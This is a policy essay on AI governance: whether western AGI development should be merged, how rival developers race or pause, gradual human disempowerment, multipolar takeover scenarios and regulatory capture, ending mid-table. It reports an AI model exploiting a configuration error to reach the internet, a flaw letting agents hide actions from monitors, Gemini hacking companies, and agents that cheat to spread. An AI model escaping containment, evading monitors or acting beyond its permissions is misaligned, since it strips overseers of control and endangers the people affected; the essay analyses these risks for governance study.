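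Later models qualify the result. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) found that the effect of regulation depends on how long the race lasts. If a developer can win soon, those that ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, and regulation may help. If winning takes a long time, society gains from more risk-taking under some conditions, so a rule that suits a short race could do harm in a long one.

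*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer could make the risk of disaster arbitrarily low, which supports the case for a protected leader. However, subsidising a developer that was only somewhat more careful than its rivals often made disaster more likely. A government that wanted to back the most responsible company would therefore have to be confident that the company was much more responsible than the others.

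### Forethought's assessment

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, weighs the arguments on both sides and concludes that merging western AGI development would probably be bad on balance. But it expresses much more confidence that the answer is unclear than that the answer is no.

A single project would reduce racing between western developers, though perhaps not by much, since teams within it might still race each other and regulation could limit racing between separate companies. Competition can also promote safety, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers can tell the difference. The 2013 model includes none of these effects.

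Forethought can't tell whether merging American developers into one project would increase or decrease racing with China. Pooling western chips would speed up American development, and a larger lead could make it easier for the United States to slow down later. But China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it faster. A merged American project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which supplies most of the advanced chips. Even if the United States kept a lead, it might not use it to slow down, because a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it hard to explain a pause.

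**Information security.** One project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and with more effort. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones. Forethought expects a merger to help more against less capable thieves than against China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive. A government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies.

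Concentration of power is the deciding factor for Forethought. With one project, no western competitor would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have little reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. Both conditions would make it easier to carry out the coups that Forethought describes in its other work. A single project would also probably have closer ties with the government, because the president's attention is limited and each project can work more closely with the White House when there are fewer of them.

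A well-designed project might offset this by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by limiting its right to lobby and to invest in the media. But a powerful project could persuade or force a government to change those policies. Competition is a more reliable pressure, because a company that withheld its best model would lose customers to its rivals.

Forethought also rejects the argument that one project is inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. To stop the leader from taking over the market, regulators could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell rivals the parameters of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. Rules like these would narrow the leader's advantage, whereas critics of AI regulation fear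 rules that would protect it.

### How strong is the verdict?

Forethought's conclusion depends on how likely misalignment is. The authors put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and say they haven't modelled the trade-off. In a simple hypothetical case, centralising cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%, and the two outcomes are equally bad. Centralising would then do more harm than good if the takeover risk started at 10%, because it would remove two percentage points of takeover risk and add three of dictatorship risk. If the takeover risk started at 40%, centralising would remove eight points and still add only three.

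Critics can also doubt that a government would regulate several companies well enough to prevent dangerous racing, and Forethought admits that good regulation is hard in such a young field. But the same government would have to supervise the single project, so this doubt counts against both options. Officials who couldn't check the work of five companies might not understand what one much larger project was doing either, and they would have no competitors to ask about it.

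Forethought also published a more direct challenge. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively prefers a project run by several democratic countries, with at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. Its author sees great value in a developer being free to pause occasionally, even for only a few months. The two notes are partly compatible, because the earlier one is mostly about a project under American control and the later one's proposal is meant to prevent any single country from having control. The later note still lists concentration of power among the main concerns, and both notes are unfinished.

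According to the earlier note, the difference between a well-run single project and a badly run one is larger than the difference between having one project and having several. So the details of a proposal matter a lot.

### Three designs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, as leader, its democratic allies, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, a project funded by several countries that became notorious for delays and rising costs. The partnership would start with one pilot model. If that went well, it would build larger ones, then absorb the remaining private and national projects, and eventually negotiate monitoring agreements with adversaries.

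Belfield ranks the partnership against private projects and a purely national one. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoidance of harmful races, and resistance to misuse. He puts a national project first for security and private projects first for feasibility, since they already exist. These rankings are his own judgments, and he considers the debate unsettled.

The US government would make most of the decisions and consult its allies, who could withdraw if they objected. The threat of withdrawal would be strongest early on, when the project needed Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chips. It would be much weaker once the AI existed, because the computers would be in the United States under American guard and an ally that withdrew could not take the AI with it.

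Forethought's 2026 design, "Intelsat for AGI", takes its name from an international organisation that ran communications satellites. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight.

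Physical controls would back up the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If it were technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could use the model until two thirds of them agreed. All members would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries that adopted the ban would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

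This design limits American power better than Belfield's, but it comes closer to creating a singleton. A coalition that banned rival projects and built the only superintelligence might soon be able to overrule everyone else. People outside the founding countries would then depend on its members to restrain one another. The author concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control.

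In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would leave development to companies. People and governments everywhere could buy shares, and the host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Foreign rivals that held shares would profit from the AI's success, which might make them less eager to race or to sabotage it. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and says he has no great conviction that it is best.

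Bostrom argues that shareholders would be a broader group than the citizens of any one country. On the Gini scale, where 0 is equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he estimates that stock ownership worldwide scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score about 0.96. But broad ownership doesn't guarantee broad control. In his example, there are three classes of stock, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders held only 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else's were in the bottom class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He says the figures are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be widespread too.

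Bostrom doesn't take a position on whether there should be one such company or several. If there are several, a competitor may sell a harmful product that one company refuses to sell, which he counts in favour of having one or very few. In the one-company version, friendly governments could subsidise the company, let it buy its competitors, and pass regulation that holds other developers back, for example by restricting their access to chips. Bostrom openly lists this kind of protection as a way to give the chosen company a big lead, while critics of AI laws fear that a company will get it covertly by presenting it as a safety measure.

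| | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Governments and companies | Member countries and investors | Shareholders anywhere |
| Who takes major decisions | The US government, after consulting allies | The United States and at least five other founders | Boards and shareholders, within the host country's law |
| Other frontier developers | Join after a successful pilot | Must stop training in member countries | Remain, or give way to one company |
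| Strongest check on the project | Allies can withhold money and chips | Split models and kill switches | Regulators, and competitors if there are any |

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI said that it wanted a competitive ecosystem, not a race with a single winner, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned in September against both loss of control to AI and one laboratory or country holding too much power. OpenAI could be expected to say this, since it would lose its independence in a merger, but Forethought has the same worry and no company to protect.

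### Could competitors slow down in 2026?

In the version of the 2013 model where everyone's capabilities are known, a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic adopted a similar policy in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

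By the autumn, however, developers were slowing down without such a lead. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. They found several, including previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

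OpenAI diverted staff as well as computers. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on protecting its systems.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether 11 days were enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

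Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

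Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Reuters took the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, raising a record $81 billion. Yet its shares rose about 10% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no clear sign that investors objected to the company slowing down.

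A company loses very little by waiting 14 days while AI improves gradually. If a new model made research 20% faster, the company would lose about three days of progress by waiting 14 days, and 18 days of progress by waiting 90. If the new model made research ten times as fast, even a 14-day wait would lose the company about four months of progress at the old speed. A company would therefore lose the most by following the rule during rapid self-improvement, and would be most tempted to abandon it then.

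Delaying a release costs more. In June the policy analyst Dean Ball explained that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up (reproduced in Willison, 2026). If that period lasts 17 weeks, a six-week delay uses up about a third of it, assuming competitors carry on as planned. If every developer delayed by six weeks, each model would still have its 17 weeks.

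In practice, the developers didn't all stop together. The three flagship releases of mid-November came about six weeks after OpenAI's pause ended, and in the same month that Anthropic was delaying its next model. OpenAI evidently remained competitive after its pause, and Anthropic released one model while it held back the training of another. Both companies seem to have slowed down without falling far behind, but the slowdowns also look modest, because the industry as a whole kept releasing models at close to its usual pace.

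OpenAI says its pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish OpenAI's figures. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories.

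The 2013 model gives a reason to be careful about publishing such figures, since teams that can see how close their rivals are may take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Companies that want to slow down together probably have to accept some of the danger of knowing each other's position.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more hopeful about competition. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. He calls this a race to the top. In the autumn, for example, OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.

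The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed that promise but says that neither company has fully kept it, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence as well as to the top, and so encourages others to do both. If Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, as he believes, copying them doesn't make up for the extra speed. Amodei writes that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' behaviour, but acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field.

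Both companies would benefit if rules made their rivals slow down too, so their calls for common limits are partly self-interested. Their pauses are better evidence of concern because pausing hurt the companies themselves. Even so, OpenAI's pause followed an embarrassing security failure, and Anthropic had just raised enough money to afford a delay. Both may also have hoped to look responsible to legislators who were considering stricter laws.

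In 2026, competing developers slowed down for days or weeks without an agreement, which is more than a pessimistic reading of the race model would predict. Nobody has tried slowing down for several months while a close rival kept training, so it is unknown whether competing developers could do it. A single project could slow down for that long more easily, at least until a foreign rival came close. But the public might learn less about why the project needed to slow down. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May, and KTVU reports that it did so only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. A secret government project could probably keep such an incident quiet for much longer than four months.

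## Could people lose control in a world that no single AI or developer rules?

If every AI developer stopped training new models, other organisations would still compete by using the existing ones. Companies, armies, broadcasters and tax offices could each hand over a little more work to AI every year because their rivals were doing the same. Some researchers think people could lose control of the world in this way, even if no AI rebelled and no company became dominant. A balance of power between developers would not prevent this.

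### Companies that no longer need people

AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* imagines one way this could happen. Competing technology firms sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software turns out to be able to do nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Eventually a group of them, which Critch calls the production web, can mine, build and manufacture without any outside supplier. Within a few years these companies replace almost all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

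Few people object at first, because goods are cheap and plentiful. Courts that judge monopolies by whether they harm consumers find no harm. Even the directors can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

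Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. But countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can lead, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Critch's collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, says that explaining such a process means looking more at market structure, including monopolies, unions and regulatory capture, than at particular firms.

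Shutting down or retraining one company's AI would achieve little if a competitor then took over its role. Critch therefore wants both to reduce competitive pressure and to build AI that strongly prefers not to push people aside. He acknowledges that researchers still have to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

Automated companies still have shareholders, however, and an AI that faithfully served them would not use up the air they breathe. The companies in Critch's story use it up partly because training has given them opaque goals that differ from their owners', so the story is also about misaligned AI. But even AI that is faithful to shareholders might not be enough to protect everyone else. Suppose a factory process earns 10,000 shareholders $10 million and does $1 of harm to each of eight billion people. The shareholders bear only $10,000 of the harm, so an AI that served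 only their interests would go ahead.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because none of them can function without people. They argue that this reason disappears as AI replaces human work.

| | How people steer it on purpose | Why it has needed them anyway | What AI could change |
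|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Choosing what to buy, striking, boycotting | Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70% | Most people lose their wages, and so their influence as customers |
| Culture | Teaching, criticising, moderating content | Ideas spread through people, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out | AI systems can spread ideas among themselves, even ones that harm people |
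| State | Voting, protesting | Citizens supply taxes, soldiers and officials | Governments can live on taxes from AI profits and use machines as police and officials |

Workers might get no warning from their pay that AI is about to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over tasks and then collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones.

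Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose people own half of the world's capital, AI-run companies that no person effectively controls own the other half, and all of it earns 10% a year. If people spend half of their return and the companies reinvest everything, after 50 years people will be about 11 times as rich but own only 9% of the total. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. If the price of land in this example rose as fast as total wealth, people could afford less than a fifth of the land they could at the start.

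People could keep their share by reinvesting more, but that might not preserve their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The cultural argument is more speculative. Its best example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The imitation did little harm, but it showed that a pattern of behaviour can spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

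On the state, Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less from taxpayers and tend to listen to them less. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people also keep their votes and pensions without working. Institutions can evidently outlast the need that helped create them. But Norway still relies on human soldiers and officials, and most pensioners have worked and have relatives who still do.

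### Why the three might fail together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another moves the problem between them. If the state taxed automated companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens who once paid for the government would depend on it for money. Officials would gain power over citizens just as the government stopped needing them. A government that protected people from manipulative AI would gain power over what they read. One that answered more directly to voters would be more exposed to whatever AI persuaded those voters to believe.

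Influence over one system can also damage the others. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. An automated company could do the same by lobbying for weaker rules and advertising the benefits of automation. If it succeeded, it could automate further and have more to spend on lobbying. No one would have to plan this, since companies already have reason to resist regulation and countries already have reason to compete over AI. Some people who have close relationships with AI companions are also trying to reduce the stigma around those relationships.

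These mechanisms are plausible, but their strengths haven't been measured, so we can't infer from them how likely the outcome is. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch of a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, but that is one researcher's personal judgment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for many tasks, people would keep much of their influence.

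Even if the risk of gradual loss of control is real, testing each model before its release would reveal little of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this risk as unintentional, involving many agents, and having no single defining event. It concludes that much of the work of managing the risk would have to happen after release, as society adopts AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complex laws are becoming, but they do not say what level of any of these would be dangerous.

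### Does competition favour selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that competition would also change the AI systems themselves. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents are likely to meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different purposes, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever works. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends this. For example, an agent that tries only to avoid being caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it.

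How far cheating spreads among AI agents depends on the number of generations. Suppose 1% of agents cheat when they gain from it, and cheaters multiply 10% more than honest agents each generation. Cheaters would make up half the population after about 48 generations. Forty-eight human generations take about a thousand years, but 48 generations of AI agents would take four years if companies replaced their agents every month.

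By the same arithmetic, if inspections and fines made cheats multiply 10% less than honest agents in each generation, cheats would fall from 1% of agents to about one in ten thousand in 44 generations. So competition favours selfish AI only if people can't detect cheating well enough to make it unprofitable. Hendrycks is pessimistic about detection because an agent that only seems useful may spread just as successfully as one that is useful.

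Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested selection on a small scale in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Their agents took turns deciding how much of their resources to give to another agent, which received twice the amount. The richest half of each generation survived, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. Selection for wealth can therefore produce cooperation. But these agents could receive something in return, and the experiment didn't test how they would treat people who had nothing to offer.

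Joe Carlsmith explains why people could lose power to many AI systems as well as to one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he notes that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have very little power in it. The risk depends on whether people are left out of power, however many AI systems share it. He thinks people's position would be tenuous if nearly all of the most capable AI systems sought power in unintended ways and also controlled most scientific and economic growth.

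Carlsmith doesn't consider this inevitable, since societies sometimes correct themselves. Accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and nearly everyone has refrained from cloning people. He finds climate change less encouraging. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem kept getting worse.

### A singleton as the cure

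A singleton could in principle stop all of this, because nobody could gain by refusing to comply. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered a future in which beings that devote everything to growth crowd out those that spend time on friendship, art or play. He argued that people could prevent this in the long run only by controlling their own evolution, which would require a singleton.

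Hendrycks describes a wartime version of the problem. Commanders on each side believe that giving AI more control over their weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of the AI, but that they will certainly lose the war if only the enemy takes that risk. Both sides therefore take it, and neither gains an advantage. If the risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control. A singleton would have no enemy, so it would not be forced into this choice.

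But a singleton would solve only the part of the problem that comes from competition. People would also lose influence because nobody would need their work, and a world government with AI soldiers and officials would need it as little as rival companies would.

A singleton would also have no rivals to correct its mistakes, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a sole organisation would attract ruthless people to fight for control of it.

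Rivals can sometimes coordinate without a common ruler. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, every country eventually agreed to phase out the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. But industry soon developed substitutes, so countries gave up little. They would give up far more by limiting AI in the economy. As Kulveit and colleagues observe, the more value is lost to a limit, the greater the incentive to get around it. Countries that accepted the limit might also become weaker than those that didn't.

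### Designs for a world of many AIs

Supporters of a plural world hope that better institutions could protect people without a single ruler.

**Property and law.** The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AI systems would have reason to respect people's property if they relied on the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. But legal systems have often protected some owners and not others. In the nineteenth century, American courts enforced settlers' property rights while the government took land from Indigenous peoples. AI systems might likewise enforce property rights among themselves but not for people, and nobody can test in advance whether they would. Even perfectly enforced property rights wouldn't stop AI systems from outbidding people for land.

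**AI advocates and bargaining.** Kulveit and colleagues propose giving people AI delegates that represent their interests and can keep up with other AI systems. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that such advocates could make agreements much easier to find, negotiate and enforce. For example, millions of people who each suffered a little from a factory's pollution could bargain together with its owners. Microsoft Research tested something simpler in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' AI agents bought from businesses' agents. The customers' agents came close to the best results only when the right seller was easy to find. They also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as a better offer. More capable agents may avoid such mistakes, but they still can't get much for a client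 who has nothing the other side wants.

Critch and others have also studied programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. If each program can verify that the other will cooperate, both can safely do so where they would otherwise have cheated. Researchers have proved that this works for some simple programs, but nobody can yet read a modern AI system well enough to prove what it will do.

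In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task, and need not include any agent with lasting goals of its own. One service might design a bridge and another check the design. Even AI research could be done by such services. Carlsmith agrees that specialised systems have advantages, but he notes that general ones adapt better to new tasks and that a well-coordinated group of specialists may itself behave like an agent. The Virtual Lab, a research system at Stanford, illustrates both points. It uses specialised tools such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but an AI agent coordinates the work. Since 2019, developers have put much of their effort into general agents.

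The best-tested part of this approach comes from ordinary computer security. The seL4 microkernel, a small program at the core of an operating system, lets each component access only what it needs, so a fault in one doesn't expose the rest. A mathematical proof shows that this isolation works as specified, and autonomous vehicles protected by seL4 withstood attacks in a test by the US defence research agency DARPA. An AI service could run inside such a system, but the proof wouldn't cover what the AI persuaded people to do.

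**Cooperative AI** is the study of how AI systems can work together and with people. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had groups of five AI agents fish in a simulated lake. The lake held up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents left each month doubled, so the group could take 50 tons a month indefinitely. But each agent could gain in the short run by taking more than its ten-ton share. All but the most capable models overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of trials. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they did. Newer models may plan further ahead. But even agents that share a resource well among themselves could exclude people from it.

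Most safety tests examine one model at a time. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. It proposes keeping such groups in controlled markets, partly or wholly sealed off from the human economy, with audits, reputation records for each agent and human oversight. The paper doesn't report a trial of this design. Sealing off the markets would also cost money, since much of the profit would come from connecting them to the real economy. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) considers both tightly restricting what agents may do and letting general-purpose agents take part in systems with several centres of authority, but it lists open problems for the second approach.

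The experiments so far have involved small groups of agents doing simple tasks for short periods. They can reveal particular weaknesses, such as a preference for the first offer, but they provide little evidence about whether people would keep their influence through decades in which most of the economy no longer depended on them.

### Would a plural world stay plural?

Larger powers can often use their resources to grow faster. Suppose one AI system controls 30% of the world's resources, and its holdings grow 5% a year faster than everyone else's. After about 17 years, it will have more than all the others combined. The others can foresee this and form an alliance against it, as European states repeatedly did against whichever of them was strongest.

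Rival states have sometimes united under one power and sometimes stayed divided. China's Warring States period ended in 221 BC, when one state, Qin, conquered the rest. Europe went from about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 to about 25 in 1900, according to the historian Charles Tilly, but none ever ruled the whole continent for long. The number of countries worldwide then rose sharply as colonial empires broke up. An AI might hold its territory together better than an empire could, because it could run all of it with copies of itself instead of governors and generals, who often rebelled.

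An alliance meant to prevent domination can also come to dominate. Hendrycks suggests that cooperating AI systems, with people's help, could form a "Leviathan", a permanent coalition that stops any one of them from dominating the rest. He warns that power within it could become concentrated and that its members might collude. It would work only as long as no member was stronger than all the others together. A coalition able to defeat every challenger would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, although its members might still check one another. The choice in a plural world may therefore be between enforcement too weak to stop a leader from breaking away and enforcement strong enough to make the enforcer supreme.

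Rival AI systems could also make peace without merging. In the fastest version of Critch's story, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories. To avoid a war, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own. People die out even though none of the three organisations ever rules the others.

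## How can safety rules come to protect the leading firms?

Whether power over AI stays divided depends partly on whether new developers can enter the market. Safety rules might keep them out even if nobody wants that. Economists have studied this problem in other industries for more than fifty years and still disagree about how common it is.

### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mostly for its benefit. He rejected the usual assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. An industry can supply the votes and money politicians need, and in return they can offer subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules against substitute products, and help with fixing prices.

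Stigler expected industries to prefer limits on competitors over cash subsidies, because new firms would enter to claim a share of any subsidy. By his figures, US quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

Consumers put up with such rules because each loses so little. Suppose a rule gives four companies $50 million each and costs 200 million people $2 each. The public loses twice what the companies gain, but each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, and nobody will spend a day fighting over $2. ProMarket (2021) notes that Stigler's argument drew on Mancur Olson's work on why small groups organise more easily than large ones.

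Stigler's best example comes from the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to loads of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A heavy truck does the same damage to the road in both cases, so the difference makes sense only as protection for railways.

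Stigler also compared weight limits across all 48 states. For four-wheeled trucks, limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances (on which trucks competed less well), and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation. But states with better roads also had a public-interest reason to allow heavier trucks, so lobbying probably does not fully explain the limits even in this case.

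Stigler's evidence on occupational licences was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large and concentrated in cities, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses. Stigler also noticed that politics can favour small firms. When the US government shared out the right to import oil in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest received 3.8%.

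### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory gives little role to people who sincerely want a rule. Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, gave them a larger one. He had expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove costly rules, but found that some feared losing them.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle compared companies that benefit from regulation to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they can then sell alcohol on Sundays without competition. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers have money to spend on keeping it. According to the Cato Institute, Yandle later concluded that social regulation lasts when both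 kinds of group demand it.

This theory helps explain why expensive rules survive. It is much less useful for judging whether a rule is good, since almost every rule benefits some company. The chemical company DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol and stood to profit from selling substitutes for the chemicals the treaty restricted, but the treaty still protected the ozone layer.

The same person can be both bootlegger and Baptist. An AI executive may sincerely fear AI and also own shares that a safety law would make more valuable.

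### Barriers that nobody intended

A rule can protect large firms even if none of them asked for it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the views of Sam Peltzman, who developed and softened Stigler's theory. Peltzman accepts that some rules improve health or safety on balance but still handicap small competitors. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which a large company can afford far more easily than a small one.

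The difference between regulatory capture and an accidental barrier matters most for the remedy. An honest regulator can redesign a rule that shuts out competitors by accident, but redrafting won't help much if the industry controls the regulator, because the industry will shape the new draft too. A startup that can't afford to comply is shut out in either case, so proving that the regulator meant well doesn't resolve the concern that the rule protects the leading firm.

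### How fixed costs reduce the number of firms

A simple model shows how a compliance cost can reduce competition without any lobbying. Suppose identical firms sell the same product at a price of *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is their total output. Each unit costs *c* to make, and every firm also pays a fixed cost *F*, however much it sells. Each firm chooses the output that maximises its profit, taking its rivals' output as given. New firms enter as long as they can cover *F*.

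The number of firms follows in four steps:

1. A firm that makes *q* units while its rivals make *R* earns (*a* − *c* − *b*(*q* + *R*)) × *q*, before paying *F*.
2. This is highest when 2*bq* = *a* − *c* − *bR*. With *n* identical firms, *R* is (*n* − 1) × *q*, so each firm makes *q* = (*a* − *c*)/(*b*(*n* + 1)).
3. The price is then *bq* above the unit cost, so each firm earns *bq*² before paying *F*.
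4. Entry stops when *bq*² has fallen to *F*.

Combining steps 2 and 4 gives

*n* = (*a* − *c*)/√(*bF*) − 1

The table shows the result when *a* − *c* is 100 and *b* is 1.

| Fixed cost *F* | Number of firms | Output of each firm | Price above unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
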